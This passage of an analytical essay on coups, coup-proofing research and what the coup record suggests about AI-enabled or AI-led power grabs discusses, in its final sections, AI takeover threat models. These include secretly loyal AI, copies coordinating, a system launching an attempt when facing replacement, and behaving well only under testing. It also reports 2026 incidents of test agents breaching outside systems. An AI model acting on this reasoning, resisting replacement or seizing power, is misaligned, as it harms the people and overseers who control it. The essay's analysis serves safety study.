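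Both findings could be right if a year at a staff college raises the risk of a coup and a three-day technical course does not, because the many short courses would then hide the effect of the long ones. But Savage and Caverley chose IMET partly because they expected the link to be weaker there than in programmes that pay less attention to civilian control, and the wider studies count against that expectation.

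Another difficulty is that the United States selects officers for their leadership potential, and such officers are more likely to lead coups anyway. Savage and Caverley answer that every country sends some of its best officers, so selection cannot explain why countries that send more of them have more coups. This is a fair defence of the comparison between countries, but it does not show that the officers who led coups had learned anything useful for leading one.

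Individual cases are also hard to interpret. In September 2021 Mamady Doumbouya and other officers of Guinea's special forces left a course run by American Green Berets, drove four hours to the capital and overthrew the president. Their attendance doesn't show that they used the training in the coup.

A coup attempt in the Gambia on 30 December 2014 has a clearer link to foreign teaching. Its military leader, Lamin Sanneh, had taken a master's degree in strategic security studies in the United States and then commanded President Yahya Jammeh's personal security force. After a purge, he fled to the United States, where he helped recruit Gambian exiles. According to Savage and Caverley, his six-page strategy for the operation was full of American military terms such as "centers of gravity" and "critical vulnerabilities".

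An affidavit by FBI special agent Nicholas Marshall in *Criminal Complaint* describes what the group expected. It is based on interviews with Papa Faal, a participant who had not lived in the Gambia for 23 years. The plotters thought that up to 160 Gambian soldiers would join them and that the guards at the president's offices would drop their weapons and run rather than die for Jammeh. Instead, the guards fired back from their towers, and Faal believed that everyone in the leading team had died. The affidavit is good evidence of what Faal told the FBI within two days of the attempt, but he was a suspect and had reason to stress that the group had hoped to avoid killing Gambians.

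The plotters had also received warnings. The Fatu Network, a Gambian news outlet, reports that the FBI questioned Sanneh in early December and that there were signs the Gambian government knew of a plot. The exiles went ahead after an informant in the Gambia assured them that nobody had exposed them.

American military vocabulary had passed easily from a classroom into a coup plan, but even up-to-date teaching could not have shown Sanneh which soldiers would fight. He had once commanded the president's guards and had known more about them than he could have learned from any manual, but that knowledge was out of date. Officers change posts, rulers replace their guards, and men who grumble in private may still shoot when attacked.

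### Over-reading a foreign success

A foreign example can also harm plotters by making them overconfident. In *Making Waves* (2014), a study of how protest and revolution spread between countries, the political scientist Kurt Weyland argues that people rely on two mental shortcuts. They pay too much attention to a vivid recent success, and they take a superficial likeness between two countries as a sign that the same thing will work at home. In February 1848 Parisians drove out their king within days, and risings followed across Europe in the next few weeks, but most of them achieved little that lasted. In *Revolution and Reaction* (2019) Weyland finds a similar pattern after Fidel Castro's victory in Cuba in 1959. Guerrillas in several Latin American countries copied Castro and lost, while conservatives and generals overestimated the danger and turned to dictatorship.

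Weyland studied mainly crowds, parties and guerrillas. He found that people made fewer of these mistakes when the leaders of large organisations, who had more information and experience, judged foreign events for them. Coup plotters have more time to think than a crowd does, but because they work in secret they hear a narrower range of opinions than leaders of a large organisation do. It is therefore unclear how strongly his argument applies to them.

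Adolf Hitler's attempt to seize power in Munich in November 1923 fits the argument well, though it is not a coup attempt by the definition used here because Hitler held no position in the state. He hoped to start a march on Berlin like Mussolini's March on Rome a year earlier. At his trial he cited Mussolini's and Atatürk's seizures of power as precedents, which is evidence of their influence, though he was also using them to justify himself. Mussolini had won because Italy's king refused to order the army against him and then asked him to form a government. The Bavarian leaders whom Hitler had forced at gunpoint to support him turned against him within hours, and the police stopped his march.

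Foreign sponsors can also read too much into an earlier success. In Guatemala in 1954 the CIA backed a small force of exiles, and President Jacobo Árbenz resigned when his army commanders would not fight for him. Several CIA officers from that operation helped plan the landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Castro's forces stayed loyal and defeated the landing in three days. CIA records document the connection, so the evidence of this mistake is stronger than it is for most plotters, although an exile invasion is not a coup.

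Hindsight exaggerates how often foreign examples mislead plotters. Gaddafi's coup succeeded, so observers rarely call his admiration for Nasser a bias. A fair test would identify which plotters, successful or not, had a foreign model in mind, and compare their success rate with that of plotters who had none. No such comparison seems to exist, and its result might be hard to interpret, because overconfidence from a foreign model would lower the success rate while better technique might raise it.

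## How governments learn from coups at home and abroad

Unlike plotters, who have to work in secret, a ruler can study foreign coups openly. He can question his ambassadors, hire foreign instructors and give his security service years to work on what they report. He also has good reason to avoid learning by trial and error. *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer Group Effects* (Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster 2015) cites figures for West Africa showing that about 71 percent of the leaders who lost power between 1960 and 2004 died violently (14), went into exile (17) or faced arrest (21).

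### How counterbalancing spreads between governments

Böhmelt and colleagues asked whether rulers divide their armed forces more when comparable rulers do. They measured division by the "effective number" of ground forces, which is one divided by the sum of each force's squared share of total personnel. A single army scores 1, and two equal forces score 2. An army with 80 percent of the soldiers and a guard with 20 percent score about 1.47, which is 1 / (0.64 + 0.04). France scored 1.7 in 1994. Russia scored 4.6 in 2000, the highest in the data.

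They defined two kinds of peer group. An institutional peer group includes all non-democracies in a given year. An experiential peer group includes all states that have had at least one coup attempt, and two members count as closer peers if their latest attempts happened around the same time. Suriname, for example, became an experiential peer of Argentina only in 1980, when it had its first attempt. Argentina had already had several.

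To test for copying, they used a spatial lag model, which is a regression with one extra explanatory variable, the average score of a country's peers. "Spatial" is a term from geography, but the peers need not be neighbours. The calculation has three steps:

1. Give each of a country's peers a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Multiply each peer's score in the previous year by its weight and add the results. If three peers score 1.2, 1.5 and 2.1 and have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, their average is 1.5.
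3. Predict the country's score this year from that average, its own score last year, and other factors such as income, population and past wars.

In symbols, the model is y(t) = φy(t−1) + ρWy(t−1) + Xβ + ε, where y is the score, W holds the weights, X stands for the other factors and ε is the part of the score the model does not explain. The number of interest, ρ, is how much higher a country's score is when its peers' average is one point higher. Because each year's score also depends on the previous year's, the effect builds up over time to ρ / (1 − φ), nearly four times the first year's effect.

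The data cover 145 states from 1976 to 2005. Böhmelt and colleagues first tested each peer group in a separate model.

| Peers | Effect after one year | Long-run effect |
|---|---|---|
| States with a past coup attempt | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| States with a past failed attempt | 0.018 | 0.070 |
| Non-democracies | 0.001 | 0.005 |

All of these effects are small. If every peer of a state with a single army went from one force to two equal ones, the first row implies that the state would in the long run move about 2 percent of its soldiers into a separate unit, raising its score from 1 to 1.04. Böhmelt and colleagues describe 0.01 and 0.04 as the response to a rise in the peers' average from France's score to Russia's. But that rise is nearly three points, so their coefficients imply responses of about 0.03 and 0.11.

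*Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects* concludes that rulers copy states with a similar coup history and that there is little evidence of copying among states with similar institutions. The evidence for the first claim is stronger than for the second. In a model that includes both peer groups, the effect was 0.026 for states with a past coup attempt and 0.014 for non-democracies. Only the first was clearly different from zero, but the gap between them is no larger than the standard error of either estimate. The online appendix redefines institutional peers as states with similar scores on a democracy scale, and those peers also have a significant effect. So do non-democracies when the appendix uses logarithms of the scores.

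Even the effect of shared coup history may partly reflect events at home. Countries without such peers are assigned a peer average of 0, although real scores start at 1, so the average jumps to about 1.7 when a country has its first coup attempt. If rulers create new units after an attempt against themselves, some of that response would appear in the model as copying from abroad. The result held after controlling for the time since the country's own last attempt, which partly answers this objection.

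They also tested the peers' estimated coup risk in place of the peers' force structure, to check whether rulers were responding to a shared danger, and found no clear effect. But the risk estimate is based mainly on income and growth, so it would miss a common shock such as the loss of Cold War patrons.

Case histories give more direct evidence of governments learning from abroad. According to Timoneda and colleagues, Cuban, British and Israeli instructors trained a new paramilitary unit for Sierra Leone's president after a failed coup in 1971, and East German advisers helped Gaddafi crush a revolt by an air force unit in 1980. They also cite research showing that Soviet sponsorship helped client rulers adopt measures against coups. These are clearer cases of techniques spreading between countries than the annotated handbook that reportedly lay on a Moroccan minister's desk, because the rulers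 hired experienced people and had no need to hide it.

### What rulers do after surviving a coup

Rulers take most of their measures against coups after an attempt at home. Timoneda and colleagues studied 139 failed coups in dictatorships, using data on 114 countries from 1946 to 2010. They measured "personalism", or how far power rests with the dictator alone, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines eight indicators. Four concern the security forces, including whether the dictator has a guard loyal only to him and whether he promotes officers for loyalty. The other four concern the ruling party and senior appointments.

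The score rose by 0.009 on average in a year without a coup attempt, and by 0.06 when the ruler survived one. Predicted scores were flat or falling slightly before a failed coup, then climbed from 0.37 to 0.50 within two years. In Iraq, the security chief Nadhim Kazzar tried to overthrow the leadership in 1973. Afterward, Saddam Hussein, then the deputy leader, tightened his hold on the regime, and the score rose from 0.52 to 0.78.

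The rulers might have gathered this power anyway. To check, Timoneda and colleagues compared 23 rulers who survived a coup with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of comparison cases that matches the survivors before the coup and is used to estimate what would have happened without it. They drew the mix from 39 rulers who had faced only successful coups, reasoning that luck partly decides which coups succeed. A year after the failed coup, the survivors' score was about 0.06 higher than the mix's. The comparison depends on that reasoning, since a ruler who survives because he is already strong would also find it easier to take more power.

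Two further tests support the claim that a failed coup has a special effect. Failed assassination attempts and the outbreak of civil wars did not produce similar increases, so a general sense of danger does not seem to be enough. The increase after failed coups was also concentrated in the security forces, where a ruler who feared another coup would act first. Over the whole period, the effect was smaller and only borderline statistically significant.

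A failed coup exposes disloyal officers. It also shows those who stayed out of it that a rival faction could have taken their places, and it greatly weakens the threat of a coup, their main check on the dictator. They may therefore accept a new guard unit or a purge that they would have resisted before the attempt.

*The Morning After* (Bokobza, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2022) found that failed coups also led to more purges of cabinet ministers, mostly senior ones and those in strategic posts. The study used data on more than 23,000 cabinet members in 115 autocracies between 1967 and 2016. Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues have re-examined it, and a public register of replications lists one attempt to reproduce it, with a mixed outcome.

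Kyzym (2025), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, argues that dictators wait for a failed coup before splitting up their armed forces, because the army might otherwise retaliate. He compared changes in this practice, called counterbalancing, in countries with and without a failed coup over the same period, and found a significant but moderate increase after failed coups.

A government's response to a coup attempt may involve little learning, as Sierra Leone shows. By early 1971 President Siaka Stevens had already begun to purge officers who belonged to the Temne ethnic group and had hired bodyguards from neighbouring Guinea. The army commander, Brigadier John Bangura, a Temne, then took over leadership of a coup attempt that nearly succeeded. Within days Stevens had brought in Guinean troops and paid loyal soldiers to accept disarmament. Less than two weeks after the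 attempt, he proposed a new paramilitary unit. Stevens already knew what he wanted before the attempt, and its failure removed the people who could have stopped him.

Scholars have disagreed over whether some rulers respond by opening up instead. Thyne and Powell argued that dictators take a failed coup as a warning to reform or face another, and that it roughly doubles the chance of democratisation within three years. Powell, Smith and Chacha (2019), in *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment*, re-examined the cases behind that result and found only 13 worldwide, six of which had also had a recent successful coup. They conclude that a failed coup usually pushes a country further along the path it was already on, because it gives both democrats and autocrats a reason to remove their opponents. The revision is more convincing because Powell helped to overturn his own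 earlier finding.

### The price of coup-proofing

An army that cannot easily overthrow its ruler may also be bad at fighting. Units that seldom train together and officers promoted for loyalty do badly against a capable enemy. Saddam Hussein's army performed poorly in much of its war with Iran. After heavy losses in 1986 he gave professional commanders more freedom, because he had decided for a time that Iran was a greater danger than his own generals. In 1988 those commanders won a series of battles.

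Powell (2017) found a similar trade-off at home in a study of authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011. Heavily coup-proofed regimes faced considerably more civil war when the risk of a coup was high, but not when it was low. Such regimes often let the regular army weaken and give their best weapons to the units that protect the ruler. A ruler who fears a coup hesitates to send those units away to fight rebels. Civil war in turn makes a coup attempt much more likely, so coup-proofing may end up raising the risk of both rebellion and a coup.

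Coup-proofing can also provoke the coup it is meant to prevent. One reason is resentment. The officers who overthrew Ghana's President Nkrumah in 1966 complained that he had favoured his own guard regiment over the rest of the army. Officers may also see that their chances are about to get worse. Suppose again that plotters value success at 100 and failure at −100. They have a 55 percent chance now and expect 60 percent next year, so waiting is worth 20, their launch threshold is 60 percent, and they wait. Then the ruler announces a guard that will cut next year's chance to 40 percent. They would not act on those odds, so waiting is now worth nothing, the threshold drops to 50 percent, and they launch at once.

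Algeria in 1967 fits this pattern. Colonel Houari Boumédiène had taken power two years earlier with the help of Colonel Tahar Zbiri, who then gained control of the army. On 10 December, Boumédiène dismissed or reassigned five members of the ruling council, including Zbiri's deputy. Four days later, Zbiri sent tanks towards the capital. He had misjudged how much of the army would follow him, and police and air force units loyal to Boumédiène stopped the tanks. Boumédiène then abolished the general staff and took personal command of the armed forces. Provoking Zbiri had worked in his favour, but he could not have been sure on 10 December that it would.

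Rulers can also draw the wrong lesson from a coup that fails. Niger's presidential guard, under General Abdourahamane Tchiani, seemed to have proved its loyalty when it defeated an attack on the palace in March 2021. In July 2023, Tchiani and the guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum, and Tchiani became head of state.

### Whether governments learn faster than plotters

Governments appear to have an advantage over plotters in learning from coups. A government that survives a coup attempt keeps its files, its interrogators and the officers who stopped the plot, and it can force captured plotters to explain how they worked. Most failed plotters are dead, in prison or without troops, so little of their experience reaches the next group. Successful plotters become the government and use what they know to defend it. Over time, rulers should therefore accumulate experience that those who want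 to replace them lose.

A government can use what it learns from coups only while it stays in power. About half of attempts succeed, and the winners often purge the people who knew how the old ruler defended himself. Any advantage from learning should therefore be greatest under long-lived regimes. Gaddafi survived attempts in 1975, 1980 and 1993 and tightened his control after each one. But even his case may not be a good test, since a ruler who survives three attempts was probably hard to overthrow from the start.

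Plotters also forget less than the argument implies. Officers who stayed out of a failed coup keep their posts and remember who joined, who hesitated and which unit arrived first. Trials make some of this public. In Sierra Leone, Colonel Joseph Momoh supplied intelligence during the 1971 coup. Stevens rewarded him with command of the army and later made him his successor as president. The lessons of 1971 helped Stevens stay in power until he retired in 1985, but they did not protect Momoh from Captain Strasser's coup in 1992.

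The success rate of coup attempts has stayed near one half since 1950 and may have risen slightly since 2003. One might expect it to have fallen if governments were gaining an advantage over plotters, but plotters choose when to launch, and that choice could hide even a large government advantage.

Suppose a new set of 100 plots forms each decade, with the evenly spread chances and 50 percent launch threshold of the earlier example. Plotters never learn, but governments learn enough each decade to cut every plot's chance of success by another ten percentage points. The last two columns show the success rate if plotters' prospects improve gradually and if they jump straight to their highest level.

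| Decade | Points off each plot's chance | Attempts | Success rate, gradual | Success rate, sudden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 50 | 50% | 75% |
| Second | 10 | 40 | 50% | 70% |
| Third | 20 | 30 | 50% | 65% |
| Fourth | 30 | 20 | 50% | 60% |

In the gradual case, governments' advantage grows for 30 years but the success rate stays the same. The growth shows only in the number of attempts, which falls from 50 to 20. The real record looks like this case.

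Coup attempts would also have become rarer if governments had learned nothing and officers had simply lost interest in taking power. Copying between governments can explain little of the fall. Böhmelt and colleagues found that counterbalancing spread only very slightly from one country to another, and Powell found no clear effect of counterbalancing on the number of attempts. Böhmelt and colleagues also say they do not know whether a policy that works in one country works in the next. If governments have gained an advantage, it probably comes from what they did after coups at home.

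A better test would look at plotters who cannot wait for good odds. An officer who expects to be arrested tomorrow will act on a small chance, as Idi Amin might have done in 1971, so the success rate of such officers is a better measure of how well governments defend themselves. If governments have been getting better at stopping coups, these officers should succeed less often now than in the 1960s. This test requires knowing what the officers in each attempt believed was about to happen to them, and nobody seems to have classified past attempts that way.

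The Cline Center's count of conspiracies could also help test whether governments learn from coups. If they do, they should catch more plots before anyone acts, so the share of known plots that never become coup attempts should rise over the decades. But governments also invent conspiracies, and researchers find more minor conspiracies from recent years because more news is online, so an increase would be hard to interpret.

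## What the coup record suggests about a first power grab with or by AI

Writers on the dangers of advanced AI have claimed that a few people could use it to seize a state. They have also claimed that AI systems might try to take power from people, and that the attempt would have to work the first time because people would shut the systems down if it failed. Neither kind of takeover has happened, so researchers have no cases to study. Coups are a natural comparison because most plotters also act once, without rehearsal, against defenders already in place.

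### The claims about AI

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers AI systems that would outdo the best human experts at planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking. It names three conditions that would make a coup easier:

- Leaders replace soldiers, officials or engineers with AI systems that obey only them.
- Someone who controls an AI project makes its systems secretly loyal to himself, so that they behave normally until he needs them.
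- A few people have sole use of the strongest systems, and everyone who might stop them has weaker ones.

AI that is openly or secretly loyal to plotters becomes dangerous once armies and governments depend on it. Plotters with sole access to AI could be dangerous even before that. Forethought expects the plotters to be heads of AI projects, heads of state or military officials, and thinks established democracies would be at risk too. In April 2025 it judged that existing AI was far too weak for such a power grab.

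The claim about AI systems themselves needs a definition of when a takeover becomes possible. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith says that AI systems have a "decisive strategic advantage" when they would succeed in killing or disempowering all humans if they tried. He describes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage.

| Kind of advantage | What would have to happen for people to lose power |
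|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI system tries, without help from others |
| Coordination | Several AI systems agree to try together |
| Short-term correlation | Several try within a short period, without arranging it |
| Long-term correlation | Several try over a longer period, without arranging it |

Carlsmith thinks that people could prevent any single AI system from gaining a unilateral advantage, and should try to. He is less hopeful about preventing takeovers by AI systems that coordinate, because the obvious way to restrain one powerful system is to use others. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* tells a complete takeover story, beginning when a fictional company called Magma trains a powerful model.

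Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, makes a related claim about the defenders. He argues that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try" by giving AI systems aims that are safe for humans before those systems become dangerous. *Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem?* explains his reasoning that a dangerously intelligent system without such aims would kill everybody, leaving nobody to try again.

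Critics replied that developers can learn from weaker systems first. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, agrees but doubts that they will learn enough. (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than people.) NASA had earlier probes, test chambers and well-understood physics, but still lost the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. France had the experience of one world war when it built the Maginot Line of forts, but in 1940 the German army came through a forest that French planners had expected to delay it for days.

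Carlsmith points out that a "critical" try isn't necessarily likely to fail. The first sip from a bottle of water is a critical try if the water is poisoned, but it almost never is. People also landed on the moon at the first attempt, after practising on missions similar enough to teach them what they needed.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked whether having only one try would also make the first AI takeover attempt fail. Another answered that both sides in a war get only one try, and the winner only has to make fewer mistakes than the loser. Coups support that answer, because a president often faces his first coup attempt from people who are also making theirs, and many countries' first attempts have succeeded.

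### Whether AI could replace a plotter's followers

Coups usually succeed or fail because of what people outside the plot do. Bolsonaro dropped his plan when two of his three commanders refused, and the Soviet plotters of 1991 called off their attack because they doubted their own troops. Forethought argues that AI could remove this dependence on other people. A plotter would not have to persuade machines that obey only him, and a crowd could not shame them into going home. He also would not have to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other units from intervening.

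The battalions example supports this argument less than it seems to. If Singh is right that coups are coordination games, a small force usually wins because the rest of the army stands aside, and a few battalions of robots would still need thousands of human officers to stand aside. Those officers might do so for the same reasons as in past coups, or they might be more willing to fire on machines than on fellow soldiers.

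AI could make coups harder. Forethought recommends that armies train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, buy them from several independent suppliers and never let one person command enough of them to stage a coup. Using several suppliers resembles counterbalancing, which seems to make coup attempts fail more often. A law-abiding AI guard also would not change sides when the plotters appeared to be winning, as a human guard might.

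It is hard to specify for an AI guard what the law requires. When Yoon declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, he was the lawful commander-in-chief, and an AI guard would have had to decide within hours that his orders were illegal. Forethought acknowledges that nobody has worked out how AI systems should act when authorities disagree about what is legal. It also warns that using several suppliers gives no protection if they all build on the same company's AI.

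A plotter who planned to use AI would still need people, but earlier than in an ordinary coup. Somebody has to approve the purchase of the machines, write the rules for who may command them and accept that one person's orders come first. Any of these people could refuse, but most would not know that they were helping with a coup, just as some soldiers under a general's orders do not. They would be less likely to realize they had a choice to make than an officer who hears a coup announced on the radio.

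The close allies of someone seizing power with AI might have more reason to refuse to help than plotters' allies do now. Forethought expects that a ruler with enough AI could replace all his human supporters after winning. In Capozza's model, officers hesitate to join a junta that may turn on them, and joining would be even riskier if the junta no longer needed any officers. This would protect a country only if the allies thought that far ahead, and many conspirators have helped a leader who later got rid of them.

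A plotter might also use AI to win over human officers. In one Forethought scenario, most of an army relies on the same AI adviser, and a few conspirators use it to tell everyone at once that the coup already has the army's support. Singh calls this "making a fact", and a single trusted adviser would do it better than a radio station. Turkey's plotters failed to do this in 2016 partly because people had many other sources of news. An army whose officers consult several AI systems and still phone each other would be harder to fool.

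An AI takeover attempt could do without human followers altogether. Carlsmith notes that no person today could take over the world without the cooperation of others, so an AI system that could do it alone would be new. If no system could, the AI systems would be in the position of Singh's officers, where each one's best move depends on what the rest will do. Copies of a single model may find it easier to predict each other's choices. An officer cannot safely ask a colleague whether he would join, but one copy can expect another with the same information to respond in much the same way.

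Carlsmith also describes how a rebellion could grow without a plan. Other AI systems might see one system rebel and join in because they expect it to win and want a share, or because its defeat would leave them worse off. Officers in a coup behave similarly. Cutting off private communication between AI systems would make a prearranged revolt harder, but would do little to stop them from reacting to an event they can all see.

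### Why a lack of attempts is weak evidence

No AI system is known to have tried to take power from people. One could conclude that none is able to, but coup plotters hold back until the odds reach their launch threshold, and an AI system that pursued power might do the same. (Words such as "try" and "expect" here describe how a system behaves, and take no position on whether it has a mind.)

The more likely a capable AI system would be to attempt a power grab, the more a year without an attempt should lower our estimate that such a system exists. Suppose an observer starts by thinking there is a 50 percent chance that some existing system could win. If a capable system would have a 60 percent chance of acting in any given year, a year without an attempt should lower the observer's estimate to 29 percent. If it would have only a 5 percent chance of acting, the estimate should fall only to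 49 percent.

Armies in established democracies are an extreme case of this. Most have gone for generations without a coup attempt, although they have far more force than they would need to occupy a capital. Forethought attributes this to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. It also suggests that many people who might misuse AI are opportunists who would consider seizing power only if they found they could do it easily. Their past restraint would be a poor guide to what they would do then.

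The launch formula also shows why AI systems might differ greatly in patience. Suppose a system values success at 100 and failure at −100, as in the earlier examples with officers.

| What the system can expect if it does nothing | Value of doing nothing | Launch threshold |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps gaining influence or gets most of what it seeks lawfully | 80 | 90% |
| Nothing changes | 0 | 50% |
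| Its developers soon replace it with a system that has other aims | −80 | 10% |

A system in the last row is in a position like Idi Amin's when he was about to lose his command. Companies replace their models often, so such cases might be common. If they are, early attempts would occur and usually fail, so a long period without any attempts would be fairly good evidence that no system was both able and inclined to act.

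*Will an overconfident AGI mistakenly expect to conquer the world?* gives another reason to expect early failures. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most tasks.) If many advanced systems differ in how well they judge their own abilities, one that wrongly expects to win may act before any system could succeed. Competition makes this more likely, because a system that waits may lose to a rival with different aims. The essay puts the chance of something like this at over 10 percent, given its assumptions about the pace of progress and the number of competing systems.

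A commenter on the essay doubts that the effect would be strong, because training should weed out systems that misjudge their chances, for example when they lose money trading shares. The commenter adds that much depends on whether there are five systems or 500. Suppose each system's real chance of winning is 25 percent, it acts if it estimates more than 50 percent, and its estimates are normally distributed around the real chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The chance that at least one system acts by mistake is then about 3 percent with five systems and about 96 percent with 500. Any such attempt would still have only a 25 percent chance of success.

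The calculation assumes that errors are independent. Five hundred copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake, so they might count as only a few systems. But they would make the mistake together, which is a larger threat than one overconfident system acting alone.

A president cannot order his army to show how well it would stage a coup, but a company can run an AI system thousands of times in simulated situations and see what it does. However, a system that behaves well when it has nothing to gain from betrayal may not do so when it has. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust him with a billion. Niger's presidential guard stopped a coup attempt in 2021 and staged its own coup two years later.

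### Skills that officers bring from their careers

Armies promote officers who can command troops, plan operations and get on with superiors, not officers who are good at staging coups. Yet these officers succeed in about half of their recorded attempts, and a country's first attempts seem to do no worse than its later ones. A person can apparently succeed at a coup with skills learned for other purposes.

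AI developers likewise train their systems on other things, mostly on text and on tasks whose results somebody can check. This training has also produced abilities it didn't directly target. Language models trained mainly to predict the next word turned out to be able to summarise documents, translate and write programs. If seizing power is largely planning, persuasion and organisation, an AI system could become good at it without ever practising a whole seizure. It would also get far more feedback on those skills than any officer gets in a career.

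One good reason to doubt that the parallel goes so far is that an officer's career gives him more than skill. Elite officers succeed far more often than combat officers, and much of that gap probably comes from the authority, troops and information that go with high office. Aydemir did worse once he had lost his command. An AI system might plan as well as a general and still have nobody who would obey it.

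Another reason is that skills improve most where results come back quickly. According to the essay on overconfident AGI, early systems will become very good at swaying public opinion, where they can see what works, and will be weaker at war, where theories of cause and effect are hard to test. By that reasoning, persuading one officer in a conversation would be much easier to learn than predicting what a whole army will do when it hears that the president is under arrest. Whether a coup succeeds depends on the second skill, which no one gets to practice much.

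Officers have a partial substitute for such practice. They have lived among the people whose choices will decide the outcome, and can ask themselves what they would do in a colleague's place. An AI system could predict the choices of its own copies this way, but may be much worse at predicting those of soldiers. Training on human writing might help, although people rarely write down which side they would take in a coup. We can learn how much it helps only from experiments with AI, because the history of coups contains no evidence about how machines learn.

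### Reading about coups, and the conquistadors

A language model has probably been trained on more writing about coups, including handbooks, trial reports and case histories, than any plotter has read. That should help little if local knowledge decides the outcome, as it did for Lamin Sanneh in the Gambia and as Singh's interviews with West African plotters suggest.

But an AI system could gain local knowledge that no foreign plotter has. If officials in a ministry use it to draft letters and arrange meetings, it handles more of the ministry's business than any one of them does. Its local knowledge would then depend more on what it can see and remember, which its owners can control, than on what it has read. Even complete records would leave gaps. In Senegal in 1962, for example, many officers may not have known whether they would support Dia until he forced them to decide.

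In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues from older history that a small group of outsiders can win anyway. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec empire between 1519 and 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and seized the emperor. In the same period, Afonso de Albuquerque captured several of the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean for Portugal. All three had a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources.

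Kokotajlo argues that an AI system could take over the world without having more power than everyone else combined. He says the Spanish and Portuguese conquerors had better weapons than their enemies, but not overwhelmingly better ones. They were also more cunning in strategy and diplomacy, because they came from countries that had been seizing foreign territory for decades, while their opponents had never met anyone like them. An AI system with a similar edge would therefore not need miraculous technology, and might win through human allies who took its advice.

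The Spanish conquests offer a clearer example of a copied technique than almost any coup. Cortés took the Aztec ruler Moctezuma captive in his own capital, and Pizarro did the same to the Inca ruler Atahualpa 13 years later. Kokotajlo presumes that Pizarro learned from Cortés. Pizarro's advantage in experience also plausibly helped him succeed, since Atahualpa walked into a trap that someone who had heard about Mexico would have avoided.

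Readers objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed a large part of its people, and an epidemic in Peru probably killed the previous emperor and so caused the civil war that Atahualpa had just won. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos. He withdrew that concession after reading three long histories, and in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from June 2020, he said his overall opinion had not changed. His best reply is that disease did not help Albuquerque, but Albuquerque took ports, which is a much smaller achievement than taking empires.

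The size of the forces also suggests that local knowledge was essential to Cortés's victory, though most of it belonged to his allies. At the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, who came from peoples that hated Aztec rule and knew the country. The battle of Plassey in India in 1757 resembled a coup with a foreign sponsor. Robert Clive of the British East India Company won it largely because Mir Jafar, a commander on the other side, had secretly agreed to keep his troops out of the fighting.

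Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque did not have to succeed at the first try. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520 with heavy losses, but he recovered among his allies and returned. Pizarro made two unsuccessful voyages down the Pacific coast before he conquered Peru. Albuquerque took Goa in 1510, lost it within months and took it again. All three could retreat to places their enemies could not reach, which a colonel whose coup fails in his own capital usually cannot do. An AI system with copies beyond its opponents' reach could also recover from a failure and try again, so the premise that its first attempt must succeed would be false.

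Kokotajlo denies that he picked only the successes, on the grounds that Cortés and Pizarro conquered the two largest empires in the Americas. Expeditions against smaller targets did worse. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528, and only four of the roughly 300 men who marched inland are known to have returned. Hernando de Soto, one of Pizarro's captains at the capture of Atahualpa, had experience as good as anyone's, but it did not suit what is now the south-eastern United States. He led some 600 men there in 1539, found no empire with a ruler to seize, and died on the expedition.

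The conquests are therefore strong evidence that a force can win without overwhelming power. They are weaker evidence that general cunning can replace local knowledge, because Cortés got that knowledge from his allies, and de Soto, who had no such allies, failed.

### What defenders learn from failed attempts

Governments that survive a coup attempt often tighten their defences, while most failed plotters lose the chance to use what they learned. AI developers seem to have an even larger advantage, because they can record everything a system did, run it again under the same conditions and change every copy at once. Carlsmith lists catching AI systems in a failed takeover attempt among the things people could learn from.

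AI systems could also learn from a failed AI power grab, since companies might train later models on published reports about it, whereas a human plotter's experience may die with him, as Lieutenant Arthur's did in Ghana. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay doubts that a failed attempt would lead people to prevent further ones for long.

*Will there be warning shots?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a stronger objection. It argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that let people stop it in time, so any disaster that serves as a warning would almost certainly come from a much weaker system. People might then act against the wrong danger. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, governments might not respond by restricting superintelligence.

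This objection is convincing if AI systems pass quickly from being too weak to alarm anyone to being too strong to fail, but less so if they spend years between those points or are good at some things and bad at others. Coup plotters have always been strong enough to cause alarm but not strong enough to be sure of success, and their failures have given governments a great deal to learn from.

The incidents of 2026 were failures of this intermediate kind, although none was an attempt to take power. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. It found that these agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand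 how the test was scored. Also in July, Anthropic, another AI company, disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

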